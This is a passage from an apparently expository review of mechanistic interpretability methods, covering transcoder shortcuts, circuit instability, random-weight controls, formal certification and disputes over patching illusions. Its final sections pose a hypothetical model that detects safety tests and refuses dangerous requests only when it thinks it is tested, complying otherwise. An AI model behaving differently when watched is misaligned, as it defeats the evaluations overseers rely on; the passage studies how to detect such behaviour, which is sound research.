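*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If *a* and *b* differ, one of *e* and *f* is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for *c* and *d*. The second layer then computes

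*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The computation takes two steps, since *i* depends on the inputs only through *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own, on all 16 possible inputs. When training favoured few active features strongly enough, the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly with eight features, all in the first layer. Four of these each activate for one of the four input combinations where the answer is yes, and they write the answer straight to the second layer's output. The transcoder has therefore become a lookup table, and a graph drawn from it would show direct paths from the inputs to *i*, with no path through the intermediate results.

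An intervention can reveal this, although comparing outputs on the 16 inputs cannot. When *e* and *g* are both 1, *i* is also 1. Setting *e* to 0 in the real network then gives *i* = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. But the transcoder's features write to *i* directly, so its graph implies that *i* would stay at 1.

Training favours the shortcut because activating another feature adds more to the penalty than having an existing feature write to another layer. Common versions of the penalty treat all of a feature's output weights as one vector and depend on its length. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers has a length of √4 = 2, while the lengths of four separate features, each writing to one layer, add up to 4. A transcoder that reads and writes at only one layer can't learn this shortcut, and one trained on the same network did recover the two steps.

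### What this means for attribution graphs

The evidence from real language models is less direct because nobody knows their true circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the prediction to features in the first two layers, while graphs from single-layer transcoders attributed it to features spread fairly evenly across the network.

The two kinds of graph also gave different explanations of how the model continues the text of a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The single-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, while the cross-layer graph had no counterpart to them and made the prediction look like pure memorisation. Suppressing the verb-list features made the model write "selling" instead, and in an invented licence it shifted the model's predictions from the present tense to forms such as "printing".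 These results support the single-layer explanation, although single-layer transcoders can also be wrong.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example of a transcoder that learned a different mechanism from the layer it was trained to imitate. The layer computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. When one particular input made up 5% of the training data, a single-layer transcoder learned a feature just for that input, even though the layer doesn't treat it specially. Olah removed the feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. Olah presents this result as preliminary, and matching those responses exactly may not be desirable in a real model.

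A direct edge in a cross-layer attribution graph is therefore weak evidence that the model goes from one feature to the other in a single step. The graph's output matches the model's, but this doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the error terms guarantee a match on the prompt the graph was built for. This seriously limits the tool's use for telling whether a model worked through a problem or recalled the answer, since it is biased towards making the process look like recall.

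A graph that shows intermediate steps is better supported, at least as far as this bias is concerned. Interventions on the original model, like those Ameisen and colleagues made on addition, can add further support. It is not yet known how often real graphs skip steps. The toy network has only 16 inputs, and a lookup table would be much harder to build for a task with millions of inputs. The experiments also covered only MLP layers, and the researchers had not yet trained transcoders with their proposed remedy, a penalty applied separately for each layer a feature writes to.

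### How much the circuit depends on the sample

Even a sound test applies only to the circuit the search happened to return. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat that circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it would change with another sample.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge had a standard deviation across prompts that was often about half of the average effect, so an edge can matter much more on one prompt than on the next. When the effects were estimated with EAP, a fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. The approximation adds noise, and a search that ranks edges by their average scores then has to keep some edges and drop others with similar scores.

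Researchers used the bootstrap to test how much circuits change with the sample of prompts used to find them. The bootstrap builds new sets of prompts by drawing at random from the original set, allowing repeats. They ran EAP-IG on 100 such sets for each of three tasks (indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and later years), using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Circuits from the bootstrap sets shared 56% of their edges on average, compared with 79% for circuits from newly generated sets of prompts and 80% for circuits from paraphrased prompts.

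Resampling the same prompts changes a circuit more than new prompts do. Part of the reason may be that a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so it has less variety than a new set of the same size. The averages also cover different tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.

The search settings mattered even more in some cases. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how EAP-IG averages its scores and which replacement values it uses gave two circuits for the later-year task, one with 10 edges and one with 28. They shared only three edges, an overlap of 8.6%. Each circuit's answers differed from the model's on about a fifth of the prompts.

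On the indirect object task, the same model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of the prompts. Differences among circuits this poor are weak evidence about whether good circuits are stable. The bootstrap circuits had a similar problem, with an average disagreement of 44%.

Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Falling below this threshold is a useful warning sign, but meeting it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct explanation. Circuits can share few edges and still perform the same computation, as the word-frequency experiments suggest, and a biased method can return the same wrong circuit every time. More prompts or better estimates can reduce instability by making the search less noisy, but they can't resolve non-identifiability,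 where two circuits would pass the test equally well even on unlimited data.

### Random networks as controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. It had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

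*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar check for neural networks. The researcher randomises the weights of a network, which removes everything it learned, and then runs the full method on it. If the method finds an equally good explanation there, its result for the trained network doesn't show that the network learned anything. With *B* random networks,

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

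With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. The test doesn't require retraining, so it can also be used on large models. Versions that need less compute randomise only one block of the network or rotate its activations.

The paper tries the test on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. But on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words go with praise. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

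These results concern probes, and circuits may do better or worse. For a circuit, the researcher would run the same discovery method on random networks and compare how well each circuit matches the network it came from. This would show whether the method finds well-matching circuits even in random networks. Shi and colleagues instead drew random circuits from the trained network, which tests whether the chosen edges do better than random ones. Even if a circuit passes both tests, another circuit might pass them too.

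### Stating the assumptions

Researchers often describe a circuit as the cause of a behaviour, but no single score can support a claim that strong. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that ablation and patching support claims about the effects of those particular edits. Concluding that the model produces the behaviour in a particular way requires further assumptions.

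Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state them. For activation patching they list three:

- The circuit contains every pathway that contributes to the behaviour.
- Patching doesn't switch on pathways that are normally inactive.
- The measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, captures what the claim is about.

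GPT-2 small's object-dependent mistakes show that the first assumption is false for the indirect object circuit, and its backup heads violate the second.

Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in the abstract whether their paper makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text would list the assumptions, give a test or a possible refutation for each important one, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption were false. They borrow this norm from econometrics, where it has clarified what disputes about causes are about, though it has not ended them.

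They support the proposal with two audits. In the first, one person read ten well-known papers and found no section on these assumptions, although six papers discussed them in part. In the second, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section. The coders judged that between 19 and 26 of the 30 used a score such as faithfulness as evidence for a causal claim without saying what would make it evidence.

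The second audit is weaker than its size suggests because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract rarely mentions a section on assumptions even when the paper has one. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu are also somewhat unfair to Wang and colleagues when they write that the indirect object study never engaged with parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues reported the backup heads and measured how incomplete their circuit was. But they did not say that their causal claim depends on completeness, and a reader could easily miss the connection.

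### A list of checks

- Score the circuit with at least two kinds of ablation. This catches scores that depend on the replacement values.
- Look at the prompts with the largest differences from the full model, because an average can hide them.
- Measure agreement separately where the model is right and where it is wrong. A circuit that does the task in its own way will usually miss the model's mistakes.
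- Compare the circuit with random circuits, and try removing its edges. This reveals scores that many circuits could reach, and edges that do nothing.
- If an explanation comes from a transcoder, change an intermediate result in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph implies. This can reveal skipped steps.
- Repeat the search on resampled prompts and with other reasonable settings, to find out how much of the circuit is an accident of the sample or the method.
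- Run the whole method on networks with random weights, in case it finds explanations where there is nothing to explain.
- Write down what the causal claim assumes and what result would refute it. This exposes conclusions that go further than the tests.

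## Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Most of the checks above compare a circuit with the model on inputs like those used to find it. An explanation can also imply how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried, for example that it will make a particular mistake. Researchers can test this by giving those inputs to the full model. If the model doesn't make the mistake, something in the explanation is wrong.

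### Counting brackets by averaging

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* has a good example of such a test. The task is to finish a Python list with one closing bracket if the list is flat, or with two if it sits inside another list. The researchers extracted a circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges, which works in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket produces a signal in the residual stream.
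2. An attention head in layer 2 attends about equally to all the text so far, so it writes the average of this signal. The average serves as the model's measure of nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model closes two brackets.

The weak point is the second step, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose that each opening bracket contributes 1, every other token contributes 0 and the threshold is 0.15:

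| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the circuit closes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one | one |
| nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two | two |
| longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one | two |
| flat list after a comment with two stray opening brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two | one |

The circuit therefore implies two opposite mistakes, and the full model made both. It closed too few brackets on long nested lists, and its errors varied with the strength of the depth signal. A comment with unmatched brackets made it close too many on a flat list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists.

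This is stronger evidence than a good score on the original lists. The search selected the circuit for that score, and a circuit that measured depth in some other way could have scored just as well. The comment would also cause errors in a model that added up the brackets instead of averaging them, but longer lists wouldn't. The test also used the full model without ablation, so ablation can't have caused the mistakes.

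One could have guessed without a circuit that long lists are harder, but in the sparse model, the match between the errors and the depth signal ties the failure to averaging. The result for dense models is weaker, because they could fail on long lists for other reasons.

A correct prediction also doesn't require a complete or unique circuit. The description leaves out 48 MLP neurons and 11 attention channels in layer 3, which partly repeats layer 2's work. Removing what layer 3 adds to the depth signal raised the model's loss on its training text by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. The two layers carry nearly the same information, so a circuit built around either would predict the same mistakes.

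Predictions can also expose a bad circuit. Drori's pruned circuits, for example, gave the wrong pronoun for two names of the same gender.

### Does the model use the same circuit throughout a task?

The bracket test needed a circuit that people could interpret. It takes less work to find a circuit for each variant of a task and compare the circuits without interpreting them. If a model adds three-digit and eight-digit numbers in the same way, its success on one is a better reason to expect success on the other. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls this consistency "circuit stability".

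To measure it, Sun gives every edge *e* a score instead of deciding whether it belongs to the circuit:

*c*(*e*) = average of [*L*(model without *e*) − *L*(model)]

where *L* measures performance on one example and the average covers all examples of one variant. The scores for two variants give two rankings of the edges. Spearman's rank correlation compares them, and equals 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Stability is the average correlation over pairs of variants. If there are several ways to divide a task into variants, the lowest average counts.

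The first case study divides addition problems for Gemma-2-2B into 64 variants by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. With a cut-off of 0.6 for the correlation, the variants fell into roughly five groups. Problems whose first number is longer formed a different group from problems whose second number is longer, even though swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, and swapping the numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. Accuracy declined smoothly within a group but dropped sharply between some neighbouring variants in different groups, such as six digits plus six and six digits plus seven.

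The match is suggestive, but causation could run in the other direction. When a model often gets a variant wrong, the effects of its edges on the right answer may be noisier, and that noise alone would lower the correlation with other variants.

In the second case study, phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, evaluated Boolean expressions such as "not (not True)". If "not" is the only operator, adding brackets around parts of the expression never changes its value. But the model used measurably different circuits with and without brackets, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added them.

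Once the expressions also contain "and", brackets can change their value. "Not False and False" is false, while "not (False and False)" is true. The circuits with and without brackets differed here too, but accuracy stayed about the same. This also happened when "or" was added. So a difference between circuits preceded a drop in accuracy in only one of the three comparisons. Sun argues that instability is desirable when the variants require different steps. This is reasonable, but it means researchers can use stability to predict generalisation only if they already know which variants should be solved the same way.

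**Sports questions.** In the third case study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judge whether statements about sport are plausible, such as one about a footballer scoring a touchdown. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before answering, raised accuracy and stability. But the "variants" were five random parts of one dataset, so they didn't differ in kind. Sun acknowledges that this is closer to measuring how much the edge scores vary from sample to sample. The result supports the claim that chain-of-thought makes the scores more consistent, but not that it helps a model apply one method to new kinds of question.

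Low stability also doesn't prove that a model changes its method. The measure counts two sets of edges as different even if they perform the same computation, and the word-frequency experiments suggest that such duplicates are common. Sun defends counting them separately, arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms is less simple and so should generalise less well.

### A guarantee for a whole region of inputs

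All these tests try a finite number of inputs, and the circuit could fail on the next one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to the network on every input in a region. Their first guarantee is

‖*f*_C(*z* | rest = *α*) − *f*_G(*z*)‖ ≤ *δ* for every *z* in *Z*

The symbols mean the following:

- *f*_G(*z*) is the output of the whole network *G* on input *z*.
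- *f*_C(*z* | rest = *α*) is the output of the circuit *C* on the same input, with the activations of everything outside the circuit fixed at the values *α*. In the experiments, these values are zero.
- ‖…‖ is the distance between the two outputs, for instance the largest difference between any pair of matching numbers.
- *δ* is the largest distance the researcher will tolerate.
- *Z* is the region. It consists of all inputs within a distance *ε* of at least one of the chosen examples *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. For images, it includes every way of changing the pixels slightly.

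*Z* contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can test them one by one. A program called a verifier works with ranges instead. If the input to a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 2, for example, its output must lie between 0 and 2. The verifier carries such ranges through the network to calculate limits on the final output. Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, so that the verifier can calculate limits on the difference between their outputs. The ranges are often wider than they need to be, so the verifier may fail to certify a circuit that does satisfy the definition.

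Like ACDC, their search tries to remove one component at a time, but it keeps a removal only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. They compared this with the same search using ordinary tests on sampled inputs, for 100 circuits per dataset:

| Images | Average size, sampled tests | Average size, certified | Sampled-test circuits that hold across the region | Average time per certified circuit |
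|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Every certified circuit holds across its region by construction. Most circuits from the ordinary search did not, though adding a few components would usually have fixed this. Certification takes longer than the ordinary search, which took less than a second.

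A second guarantee deals with the choice of ablation. It keeps the input fixed at each example *x*ⱼ and lets *α* vary over all the values that the rest of the network takes on inputs in *Z*:

‖*f*_C(*x*ⱼ | rest = *α*) − *f*_G(*x*ⱼ)‖ ≤ *δ* for every such *α*

Only 33% to 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard. Certified circuits were about the same size as those circuits, but took up to 90 minutes each on average, depending on the dataset. For small networks, certification removes much of the doubt about scores that depend on one replacement value.

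Neither guarantee extends beyond the region. A certificate for slightly altered photographs of a traffic sign doesn't cover the same sign in snow, and one for short lists of brackets wouldn't cover long ones. The guarantees also limit only the distance between outputs, so the circuit could reach the same output as the model through different steps. And they depend on verifiers that can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. These experiments used small vision models from a verification competition.

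### A guarantee for changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the instability described earlier, in which a circuit changes with the prompts or images used to find it. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability *p*, and run the algorithm on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component makes it into the circuit.
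3. Keep a component if the counts show, with high confidence, that its chance of selection is above a threshold *τ*. Certify it as outside the circuit if its chance of exclusion is above *τ*. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves it out.

The deletions are what make a guarantee possible. Suppose someone changes *r* examples. In a fraction *p*ʳ of the runs, the deletions happen to remove all the changed examples, so the change can't affect those runs. It can therefore lower a component's chance of selection by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. A component that starts above *τ* keeps a majority if *τ* − (1 − *p*ʳ) is at least ½, which holds for every *r* up to

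*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

The settings for images are *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95. The formula then gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced image. With *p* = 0.99 and the same threshold, it covers 59 changes. Anani and colleagues used this setting for one test of GPT-2 small on the later-year task, with a dataset of 100 prompts. Each run keeps only one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would keep none, so the result also depends on what the algorithm returns without any data.

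The paper states the guarantee too strongly. It claims that the certified circuit stays the same after the changes, but the proof shows only that each certified component keeps its majority. Suppose the algorithm always selects a component unless one misleading image is present. Adding that image leaves the component's chance of selection at 60%, because 60% of runs delete the image. This is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so rerunning the whole procedure would drop the component.

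The method takes much less computation than formal verification. For a ResNet-101 image classifier, 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one, because the algorithm scored each image once and reused the scores. A search that trains masks on the whole dataset couldn't save time like this. Small datasets limit how much change the guarantee can cover. With 50 images per class, circuits certified against 11 or more changes became noticeably worse, while with 1,000 images, even those certified against 59 changes did well.

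### Certified circuits on shifted data

Anani and colleagues then tested whether circuits found on ordinary data still worked on unusual data. The first four rows are for ResNet-101, and the last two are for GPT-2 small. Size is the share of components kept.

| Test data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of ordinary circuit | Accuracy of certified circuit | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
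| ordinary photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| objects in unusual settings | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| harder indirect object prompts with distracting text | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |
| later-year prompts with distracting text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0.8% |

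The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate. Keeping every component that appeared in more than half of the runs helped less, so abstaining from uncertain components has a benefit beyond that of averaging. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces, while many of the neurons left uncertified by abstention responded to hands and wrists. On a vision transformer, however, certification changed peak accuracy by at most about two points.

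The certified circuits' high accuracy is a problem for predicting the model's behaviour. The full model gets 7% of the deceptive photographs right and the circuits get 94%, so the two can give the same answer on at most 13% of them. The image test is also lenient, because each circuit belongs to one class, such as crocodiles, and only has to recognise images of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. For both methods, the table reports scores for the circuit size that did best on each test set, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

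These results are good evidence that certification keeps components related to the class and removes some that respond to its usual surroundings, but they are not evidence that the circuit can be used to predict what the model will do on unusual images. Stability alone isn't evidence of this either, because an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same edges would pass with a perfect vote.

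### Why a guaranteed circuit can have rivals

A proof that one circuit matches the network doesn't exclude others. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six components, whose outputs are

*x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ and 0

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are inputs of 0 or 1, and ⊕ is XOR. The network combines all six outputs with XOR. Equal values cancel, so the result is always *x*₂. The first component alone also gives *x*₂, as do the second and fourth together, since *x*₁ ⊕ (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) = *x*₂. These two circuits have no components in common, yet both match the network on every possible input. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 match the network in this way, and five of those would stop matching if anything were removed.

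The example also shows how a search that removes components one at a time can get stuck. The first three components together give the right output. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing the second and third together does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, certifying a circuit against changes in both inputs and ablation values prevents this problem. The search then returns a circuit with no smaller working circuit inside it. But there may be another such circuit elsewhere in the network, and which one the search finds can depend on the order in which it tries the components.

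The dataset guarantee has the same limitation for a different reason. Suppose a network has two separate pathways, each sufficient for a behaviour, and the discovery algorithm can include only one. If the first scores slightly higher on every prompt, the algorithm selects it in every run. The method then certifies that the first pathway is in the circuit and the second is not, even though the second would work equally well. If the two pathways score about the same, the algorithm selects each in about half of the runs and the method abstains on both, so the certified circuit may contain no pathway that works.

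### How hard it is to find the best circuit

One would have to rule out every other circuit to show that a circuit is unique, and every smaller one to show that it is the smallest. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the computation needed for such tasks grows with the size of a multilayer perceptron.

Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most *u* neurons for one given input is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, since one only has to run it, but no algorithm can find one quickly for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit can be hard, and the problem belongs to a class believed to be harder than NP.

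Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty in general, and under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm always finds a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Similar results hold for finding small sets of neurons whose ablation changes the output, and for finding neurons that every sufficient circuit needs. Counting a network's sufficient circuits is also intractable, so there is probably no fast general method for it.

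These worst-case results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every network, but trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. The proofs treat single neurons as the components, so they apply most directly to neuron-level circuits, including those in the MLP layers of transformers.

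Some more modest goals are achievable, such as finding a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal is known to break it. For a given input, the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so if neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, at some point a single removal must break the circuit. A binary search can find such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit, though many of them may do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC is well suited to finding circuits of this kind, which would help explain why it gives useful results without reliably finding minimal circuits.

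Testing a small group of neurons for redundancy is also feasible, because the computation required grows quickly with the size of the group but only moderately with the size of the network. This is why Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in a language model.

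## Which alignment tasks need a single circuit

Nobody can rule out every rival circuit in a large model, so it matters whether a researcher needs to rule them out. Méloux and colleagues describe two views. The pragmatic view is that an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the model, even if other explanations work equally well. The stricter view is that an explanation should provide understanding, and that someone with several incompatible explanations doesn't yet understand the model.

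### Pluralism and underdetermination

Explanatory pluralism is the philosophical view that one thing can have several good explanations, because people ask different questions about it or describe it at different levels of detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies this view to neural networks and rejects the assumption that each network has one true decomposition into parts. Pluralism explains how an account in terms of attention heads and one in terms of neurons can both be right. It doesn't reconcile the circuits for XOR, because Méloux and colleagues found conflicting explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail.

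Those conflicts are closer to underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several incompatible theories. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. This comparison slightly understates the problem, because the two versions of mechanics make matching predictions only because physicists can translate one into the other, while two circuits that agree on some prompts may disagree on the next.

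The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that one can accept a theory because it predicts what we observe, without believing its claims about things we can't observe. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests treating a model's features similarly, as useful tools that may not be the model's real concepts. But researchers can read and change every activation in a network, so they can test much of what differs between rival circuits.

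Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a stricter standard than matching the model's outputs. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the model's own. This standard requires a single correct account, which must include both pathways if a network has two for a behaviour.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

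The choice between these views affects how researchers read experiments. Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's whole activation, while subspace patching replaces only the part that lies along a chosen direction. If *v* is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

new activation = *h*_B + (*v* · *h*_A − *v* · *h*_B) *v*

where *h*_A and *h*_B are the activations on the two inputs. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction that changes the model's output in the intended way when patched. It is tempting to conclude that the model stores the relevant information along that direction.

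Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this conclusion can be an illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

Only *h*₃ carries the input to the output. The unit *h*₁ is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit *h*₂ is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero. Patching from input 5 into input 1 gives:

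| What is patched | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches give the output for input 5, but the second leaves *h*₃ unchanged. It uses the variation in *h*₁ to switch on *h*₂, which creates a pathway the network never uses on normal inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used DAS on the indirect object task to look for a direction that represents which name comes first, searching both the residual stream and an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant.

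| Patched activation | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that doesn't influence later computation eliminates most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole layer slightly favors the correct name. The residual stream direction passes both checks.

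Another possibility is that the MLP layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because they found such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They also expect these directions in every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task. But they admit they have no definition of the true explanation to compare against.

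### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that normal activations often vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a real representation can also have a disconnected part. They see these results as facts about how networks represent information.

They support this by applying the test to *h*₃, the good direction in the small network. After they remove its disconnected part, patching what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the original effect. However, they don't rescale the remaining direction to length 1. They claim that rescaling would make the result worse, but with the patching formula above, the rescaled direction gives 5, the full effect. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same steps. The test therefore doesn't reject the good direction,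 but it can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which is a problem.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the evidence from language models is stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a null result. But a patch can greatly reduce the right name's lead without changing any answers, for example by lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues consider the reduction important because several components often contribute to the same task, and three with this effect could together change the answer.

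Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on changing facts, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just make the model return the other fact's answer. This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

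Méloux and colleagues see the dispute as a difference in goals, since an explanation can be useful for prediction and control even if it misrepresents the mechanism. This is only a partial answer, because Wu and colleagues judge explanations by how well they allow control and also say that a perfect score gives insight into the network's causal mechanisms. And a direction that changes 4.2% of answers gives little control, so it would fail on pragmatic grounds too.

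### How often patching creates a new pathway

Later work made the disagreement easier to test. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often produce activations unlike any that normal inputs produce. In the small network, for example, no input gives the activations 3, 2 and 1. They argue that the difference is harmless if later computation ignores it and harmful if it activates a hidden pathway. A hidden pathway matters much more if the researcher claims to have found the model's normal mechanism than if they only want to change an answer.

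Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an unusual activation could switch them on. The researchers could then turn the pathways off to see whether a successful intervention had depended on them. When the pathways visibly pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on a task of choosing "he" or "she" got most of their effect from the pathways.

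In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task when the researchers barred DAS from using the main directions that carry the answer. So DAS readily uses hidden pathways if they exist, but such pathways don't seem common in the smaller models. Checking for out-of-range neurons often misses pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range. Liu and Chen also intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions, so the low rates are weak evidence about MLP layers.

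### A model that detects tests

No experiment has compared alignment tasks by whether they need a unique circuit, so the rest of this section uses a hypothetical example. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests when it detects a safety test and complies otherwise. It has two circuits that detect tests and share no components. Circuit A responds to phrases common in tests, and circuit B responds to fake details, such as made-up email addresses. Either circuit alone can make the model refuse.

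| Prompt | Full model | Prediction from A alone | Prediction from B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary test, with both cues | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| genuine request, with neither cue | complies | complies | complies |
| reworded test, with only fake details | refuses | complies | refuses |
| genuine request with a stock phrase | refuses | refuses | complies |

The circuits found in language models are rarely this cleanly separated, but the example makes the differences between the tasks easier to see.

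### Forecasting behaviour

Forecasting requires correct predictions, which several circuits can give. If the first two kinds of prompt make up 98% of the total and the other two 1% each, A and B are each right 99% of the time. Someone who wants to know how often the model will refuse can use either one. The same was true of the two redundant layers in the bracket-counting model.

For common prompts, it would be easier to run the model and count the refusals than to use a circuit. A circuit is more useful for predicting how the model will respond to prompts nobody has tried. For example, Circuit A correctly predicts that the model will refuse a genuine request that contains a stock phrase, a refusal that ordinary tests would not reveal.

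### Showing that a harmful mechanism exists

One well-tested circuit, A, is enough to show that the model can detect tests. A researcher could copy A's activations from an ordinary test into a genuine request. If the model then refuses, but copying A's activations from another genuine request has no effect, A probably carries information about whether the prompt is a test. Finding a second circuit later wouldn't undermine this result.

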